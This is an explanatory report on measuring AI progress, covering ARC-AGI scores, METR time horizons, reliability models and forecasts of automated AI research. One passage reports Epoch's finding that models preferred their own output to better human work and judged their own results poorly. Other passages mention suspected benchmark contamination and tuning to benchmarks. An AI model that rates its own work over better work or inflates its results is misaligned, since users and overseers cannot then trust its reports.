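Filtering out questions that models can answer also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 submitted questions have this fault. A model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so all 20 pass the filter. If the models can answer 90 percent of the 980 sound questions, only 98 of those pass. Faulty questions then make up 17 percent of the exam, compared with 2 percent of the submissions. Human reviewers can remove them, but an exam made this way needs much more checking than an ordinary one, and the highest score a model can get by answering correctly may be well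 below 100 percent.

### ARC-AGI: from almost nothing to almost everything

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new from very little information. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of simple games without instructions, so the player must discover the controls, rules and goal.

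| Version | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 100% on an adapted setup, 70.3% for the same model on the standard one |

The 3 percent figure comes from the paper in which Chollet and colleagues presented ARC-AGI-2. The November figures for the first two versions come from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

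Straight-line forecasts would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress. The winning contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from about 20 percent in 2020 to 53.5 percent in 2024. At that rate it would have reached 100 percent in about 2030, but leading models were already at 98.5 percent by June 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to 95.8 percent in only 18 months.

Each new version exposed a weakness that high scores on the previous one had not revealed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, explains that ordinary language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, however much data they learned from. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason step by step before answering, made much more progress. But o3 scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 on the first version. Its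 success on ARC-AGI-1 had depended on the puzzles being short.

People could do the harder puzzles without any training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. One person would not necessarily score 100 percent, so a model at 95.8 percent may already be better than most individuals.

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 implied little about how well a model could explore an unfamiliar situation, which ARC-AGI-3 tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

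The foundation also suspects that models were trained on puzzles like those in the earlier versions. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the results. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

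The foundation's yearly contest uses puzzles that no developer has seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The systems could not have memorised the answers, but they could still have trained on millions of similar puzzles, which may also help explain why the score rose so quickly. When a computer can generate new examples and check the answers, developers can work on the remaining part of a problem at an enormous scale. The builders of self-driving cars could not do this on real roads.

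### One model, two scores

Part of the missing score on ARC-AGI-3 came from the way the foundation ran the test. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model that was otherwise so capable.

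OpenAI was puzzled too, since the model had solved old open problems in mathematics. According to The Decoder, the explanation was that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it was like a person who couldn't remember why they had made their last move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material when it ran out of room. With these settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

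OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it used one setup, without any company's special settings, to make the comparison fair. Both arguments are reasonable. A customer can switch on the settings and cares what the model can do with them, but a researcher comparing models from different companies wants everything else to be equal.

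By September the foundation was publishing scores for both its standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and an adapted setup, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and 100 percent, respectively. The choice of setup can change the ranking, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the standard one with 81.2 percent, according to Faisal.

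The setup does not explain most of the progress, though, because OpenAI's best score on the standard setup rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in eight weeks. The scoring is also demanding, since a model loses credit for using more moves than people do. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 percent, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. Since June 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have scored exactly 98.5 percent on it, and none has scored higher. The same ten range from 89.2 to 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Most likely, they all miss the same few puzzles on ARC-AGI-1. Someone would have to examine those puzzles one by one, as the ImageNet reviewers did, to find out whether they are unusually hard or faulty.

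The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first scores may well be low, since the foundation designs each version to measure what people can still do and AI can't. But a low first score is a poor guide to how long models will take to approach a perfect one. First scores on ARC-AGI-3 were lower than on ARC-AGI-2, and a model reached 99.9 percent on the adapted setup in less than six months.

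## AI agents: from half of tasks to nearly all

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on a computer by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing errors. METR, a research non-profit, measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. By November 2026 the best agents had a horizon of about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every four months.

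But a company can't trust an agent with a week of unchecked work if the agent fails half the time. If agents are equally likely to fail at every point in a task, then at that pace they would take about two years to go from 50 to 99 percent success on tasks of a fixed length. Later analyses of METR's data suggest it would take longer, perhaps more than three years. METR has too few tasks to measure 99 percent reliability directly, so its data can't show which estimate is right.

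### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By early 2026 its test set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Because these people have never seen the project before, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Someone who knew the code would probably be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time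 horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the task length t at which log₂ t = α/β. METR reads the 80 percent horizon off the same curve at p = 0.8.

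The 50 percent figure is the most widely reported because it is the easiest to estimate. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths. Faulty tasks would also distort a 99 percent estimate far more than a 50 percent one. If only 2 percent of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could have a 99 percent horizon, because none could succeed on more than 98 percent of tasks at any length.

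### The latest horizons

| Agent | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

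The figures for the two Opus models come from a March 2026 post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Those for Mythos come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

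METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, using agents released since 2019. After METR (2026) enlarged the task set, the estimate for agents released since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for November.

The enlarged set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but agents were almost immediately able to solve many of them. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Only five tasks took people 16 hours or more and none took over 30, so METR labelled every time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon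 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Cotra's forecasts show how a shortage of hard tasks can cause trouble. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours, largely because of one measurement, the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, the November figure is at the top of her January range and well under half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the task set had changed by then and the year wasn't over.

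The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would matter a great deal when comparing agents with people, but it would shift a forecast date by about five months, or 1.2 doublings.

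*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady trend comes partly from the fitted curve, because each extra task an agent solves is almost bound to continue the trend. This is a good reason to distrust individual points, especially where there are few tasks. But the curve doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the growth over time is a real finding.

### Ord's half-life model

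The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate an agent's horizon at any other success rate from its 50 percent horizon. He assumed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it hasn't failed yet, stays constant. This would make sense if a task were a chain of steps and a mistake at any step could ruin the whole task.

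Call the 50 percent horizon T. A task of length 2T consists of two stretches of length T, and the agent gets through each with probability one half, so it completes the whole task a quarter of the time. It completes a task of length 3T an eighth of the time. For a task of any length t, the chance of success is

p = 2^(−t/T).

In Forethought's web version of the paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord compares T to the half-life of a radioactive atom. The agent's chance of getting through another T without failing is one half, however far it has already got. T is measured in human working time, so an agent that works faster than a person doesn't get a longer half-life.

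Solving for t gives the length of task an agent can complete at a success rate p:

t = T × log₂(1/p).

The horizon is about 1/3 of T at 80 percent success, 1/7 at 90 percent, 1/70 at 99 percent and 1/700 at 99.9 percent. If T is 40 hours, an agent would complete 99 percent of tasks that take a person 35 minutes.

### How long each nine takes

Forecasters often want to know when agents will be reliable at a particular job. On tasks of length t much shorter than T, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t/T. Cutting that rate tenfold, which adds a nine to reliability, therefore requires T to grow tenfold, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings. Each nine takes about 13 months if T doubles every four months, 23 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, and 12 months at the recent 3.6 months.

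For tasks that take a person eight hours, the half-life model gives this timetable:

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon required | Months after reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 0 |
| 90% | 53 hours | 11 |
| 99% | 552 hours | 24 |
| 99.9% | 5,542 hours | 38 |

Measured in percentage points, progress would seem to stall after about a year, even though the horizon kept doubling every four months. Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work, is therefore compatible with exponential progress, as long as each doubling of the horizon also takes the same amount of work.

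Equal time may not mean equal work, because developers may be spending more each year. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the recent fast progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

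The larger horizons in the table also may not mean much. A horizon of 5,542 hours is almost three years of full-time work, and Cotra doubts that many tasks are that long. People split most large projects into pieces that take days or weeks. Once agents can do the same, she argues, the horizon could rise sharply, because an agent that consistently completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. But better project management wouldn't necessarily make agents more reliable at an eight-hour task, so if the horizon grows for that reason, the timetable above will be too optimistic.

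### Evidence that the hazard rate falls

GPT-5's two horizons already fit the half-life model poorly. Its 50 percent horizon was 137 minutes, so under the model its 80 percent horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR's curve gave 25.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success becomes

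p = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

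A falling hazard rate makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord first estimated. On a task ten times the 50 percent horizon, the success rate is 0.1 percent with a constant rate and about 6 percent with k = 0.6. On short tasks the effect reverses, because more of the danger comes at the start, and even a short task has a start. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two versions give very different lengths:

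| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard rate | Task length, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

Each extra nine of reliability then takes longer too. Cutting failures tenfold requires T to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k), which is about 13 for k = 0.9 and 46 for k = 0.6. At a four-month doubling time, that takes 15 or 22 months instead of 13. Getting from 50 to 99 percent on a fixed task takes 27 or 41 months instead of 24. These figures assume that k stays the same as agents improve. Ord notes that, so far, newer agents have lower hazard rates overall but much the same k.

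The Weibull figures are still uncertain. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits about equally well, with each curve fitting better for seven of the 14 language models. The two nearly coincide for success rates between 20 and 80 percent, where most of the evidence is. At 99 percent, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

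METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, because the 80 percent horizon has done so. Under all these formulas, if their shape stays fixed, the 99 percent horizon also doubles every four months, whether it starts at 35 minutes or two minutes. How far it lags behind the 50 percent horizon remains uncertain.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best agents' 50 percent horizons passed this range long ago, but their estimated 99 percent horizons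 fall in or near it, where a tiny change in reliability could move the horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

### Tasks that fail every time

Ord and Hamilton inferred the hazard rate by comparing agents' success on short and long tasks, rather than using records of when agents went wrong. The rate can therefore appear to fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, because some kinds of task are much harder for them than others.

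Suppose half of all tasks use a programming language familiar to an agent and half use an unfamiliar one. The agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the familiar half and one hour on the unfamiliar half, so it completes 75 percent of one-hour tasks overall. Given that result, a single constant hazard rate would imply 5 percent success on ten-hour tasks, but the agent completes 47 percent, nearly all of them in the familiar language.

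METR's results show this kind of split. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Chance can't explain this, because an agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Opus 4.6 had a similar record on the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. It solved four reliably and ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

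A split like GPT-5's is partly good news for users. If they could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the reliable third, they could let the agent do those unattended, much as Waymo could offer a driverless service by choosing its streets. The half-life model has no such group of safe tasks. But more attempts won't solve the third that always fails, and an average success rate can't show how soon developers will learn how to solve those tasks.

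### Checking and retrying

The split limits how much retries help. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance on every task, and somebody could recognise a correct result, three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time and ten attempts 99.9 percent. With a third of tasks always succeeding, a third always failing and even odds on the mixed third, three attempts succeed on only 62.5 percent of tasks, and no number of attempts gets beyond 67 percent.

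Where failures are random, checking can cut the failure rate tenfold without any improvement in the underlying model. An agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a 40-hour project half the time. If it is equally likely to fail in any hour of work, it completes a four-hour piece of that project 93 percent of the time. With a perfect check after each of the ten pieces, and one retry when the check finds a failure, the agent completes the whole project 96 percent of the time, for about 7 percent more work. If the check misses half the failures, that falls to 70 percent.

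METR's horizons already include part of this gain, because agents can test their own code during a run. A forecaster who adds the full benefit of retries to a measured horizon would count some of it twice.

Checks also work best where a program can recognise a correct answer, as it can for all the tasks used to measure the original horizons. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

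*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference judges its own work poorly, so on tasks like these it can't count on retries to bring its success rate close to 100 percent.

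## Automating AI research: share of tasks done and speed gained

AI models now write most of the code at leading AI labs. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the coding figures are poor measures of how much of AI research is automated or how much faster it has become.

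Several things could explain the gap. AI doesn't yet do all the work, experiments need scarce computing power, and some of the extra code is worth little.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job brings a limited gain, because the other parts take as long as before. Suppose a job takes one day. A share f of that day goes on work that AI can do s times faster, and the rest stays the same. The job now takes (1 − f) + f/s of a day, so

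speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 90 percent of a one-day job five times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 of a day, and the overall speed-up is about 3.6 times. If AI does the same 90 percent instantly, the other 10 percent still takes a tenth of a day, so the speed-up is 10 times.

| Share of the work sped up | 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
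| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 | no limit |

If AI works five times faster than humans, raising its share of the work from 90 to 99 percent increases overall speed by about a third. If AI works instantly, the same change increases overall speed tenfold. The last few percent therefore matter more as AI gets faster.

In the formula, f is a share of the time the job used to take, so a share of lines of code is a poor substitute for it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI now did the work that filled 80 percent of that time, f would be only 40 percent. Even if AI did that work instantly, research would be just 1.7 times faster.

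Anthropic has run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer helps, but the company estimates it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### Bottlenecks in models of economic growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) makes a similar argument about whole economies. It models production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The effect of automation depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks are poor substitutes, the automated ones become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their money on what machines can't do. Farming, for example, became much more productive, and food now takes a small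 share of spending in rich countries. In such an economy, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

In this model, automation can continue forever without growth exploding. Suppose automated tasks take no time and the share not yet automated halves each year, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. By Amdahl's formula, the speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold to 40-fold. This growth is rapid but steady, and the speed-up becomes unlimited only if the remaining share reaches zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones also describe cases in which growth explodes, such as when machines can do all the work of producing new ideas.

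In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later estimated how much these bottlenecks, or "weak links", would matter for the US economy. In their estimates, automation accelerates growth, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. An AI lab could move much faster because most of its work happens on computers, while a national economy also includes building houses and caring for the sick.

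### Getting around the remainder

Amdahl's formula assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of work after automation as before. In practice, researchers can change the mix. When code takes little effort to write, they can test ten ideas quickly instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers put their time where it helps most, the formula becomes

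speed-up = [(1 − f) + f × s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0, no task can substitute for another, and the speed-up follows Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches s^f. When AI does 90 percent of the work five times faster, σ makes little difference. The speed-up is 3.6 at σ = 0, 4.0 at 0.5 and 4.3 at 1. When AI is instant, the speed-up is 10 at σ = 0, 100 at 0.5 and unlimited at 1. So forecasters who agree about how much AI is helping today can still disagree enormously about how much it will help in a few years.

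Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used similar formulas to estimate how much more research eight times as much code implies. Strict Amdahl reasoning can't explain the eightfold rise. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double their research, and therefore their code. Either code is replacing other kinds of work, or much of the new code isn't necessary. With σ at 1 and half of the original time spent coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output.

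That conclusion depends on a new line of code being worth as much as an old one, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with it. If AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, and half of what it does is barely useful, the eightfold rise is worth only a 2.7-fold one, and research output per person rises by a factor of 1.6. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

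Surveys of staff have a related problem, because people also use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work with AI. As an example of such extra work, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that would have taken a person an estimated four years. The fixes cut one class of errors a thousandfold, but nobody had planned to spend four years on them, so they didn't speed up the next model by four years.

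The remainder can also shrink as models improve. People often name research judgment as the part that AI can't do, so Anthropic tested it on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Models were therefore getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes but were still far from matching their good decisions.

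A lab can also drop some of the remaining tasks. If it drops half of a 10 percent remainder, the limit on its speedup rises from 10 times to 20 times. Dropping a few meetings and reports may do no harm. Dropping code review is riskier, because undetected errors create more work later, as happened with the wiring at the Vogtle reactors.

### Work that is mostly right

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work shows why it is hard to say what share of a job AI can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the background information and use tools as an employee would. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong found that in November two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

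By then, Claude Fable 5.2 could do 82 percent of Epoch's work as measured by average quality, but it could not finish any task to the staff standard. To see how both can be true, suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently. It meets all 20 only 2 percent of the time. At 95 percent per requirement it finishes 36 percent of tasks, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Someone counting finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

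For now, a person has to find and fix the faults in AI's work, and finding them can easily take longer than fixing them. Suppose a report normally takes ten hours, and AI instantly produces a draft that is 82 percent right. Fixing the other 18 percent takes 1.8 hours, which alone would make the work 5.6 times faster. But if finding the faults takes another three hours, the work is only 2.1 times faster.

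### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR avoided the problem of counting tasks by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improved. For 11 weeks from August 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the models' progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

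The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

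According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration, but it thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most important part for forecasting the remainder.

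The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't conflict with Epoch's finding. Models could be improving twice as fast on such tasks while still failing to pick out the key result of a research project.

### What twice the pace requires

A doubling of overall progress is more impressive than it sounds, because researchers' work is only one of the things that drive it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

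1. Progress comes from training with more computing power and from better software. If each used to provide half, and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total: 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't speed up, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour.
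3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough guess to ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's guess. But if Amdahl's law holds strictly, a tenfold speed-up of labour means that AI has taken over at least 90 percent of researchers' former work. Such a high share is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results, even allowing for the stronger models that Anthropic uses internally. The staff's estimate is also far above that of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose *My picture of the present in AI* had put the speed-up for research engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI at about 1.6 in the spring of 2026.

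AI's help may have grown that fast in half a year, but the squaring in Cotra's second step magnifies any error in the starting figure. If overall progress was only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included every developer, and software accounts for half of that progress, then software was improving 1.8 times as fast and labour had sped up only about threefold.

Even the lower figure is higher than some well-informed forecasters had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

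### Forecasting the remainder: from gaps to time horizons

Since 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has forecast the automation of AI research and has repeatedly changed how its forecasts treat the part that is not yet automated.

In its first method, the group forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then listed the gaps between an AI that could do this and a superhuman coder, an AI that could do a lab's coding better than its best engineers. The gaps included longer projects, larger codebases, working without ready-made feedback and handling several connected projects at once, plus an allowance for gaps nobody had thought of. The forecasters estimated how long each gap would take to close and added up the times.

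This was a sensible way to treat a high benchmark score, because it counted saturation as the start of the remaining work. But the forecasters relied mostly on judgment to estimate how long that work would take. With Eli Lifland's estimates, the model gave December 2028. His own median was 2030, he recalled in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, because he had added time for problems he couldn't foresee.

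In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the forecast at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the objections was to the way the group extended time horizons. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

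T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Twenty doublings take 8.8T and ten take 6.5T, so a model with a horizon a thousand times shorter would reach the goal only about ten months later. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10 percent, for which there was little evidence, and much less on what models could already do.

In December 2025, the group replaced its model, which used a list of gaps, with one that forecast when AI would reach a time horizon long enough for an automated coder. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The median forecast was late 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and early 2032 for Lifland. These dates were later than before, mainly because the new model included a smaller research speedup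 from AI that could not yet do all the coding.

By April 2026 the dates had moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. METR had revised its measurements, newer models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he required, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

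### Measured speed-up and the end of the tail

The weak point of this approach was the choice of threshold. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore added two other measures: the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster a lab's software engineers work with AI.

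The group preferred uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters tracked the uplift minus 1 and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The remaining number of doublings is then

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2,

which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If it needs an uplift of 32 instead, as in the group's full model, the date moves by less than four months. The starting point matters much more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study of developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current uplift. Starting from there would take almost nine doublings, or nearly four years.

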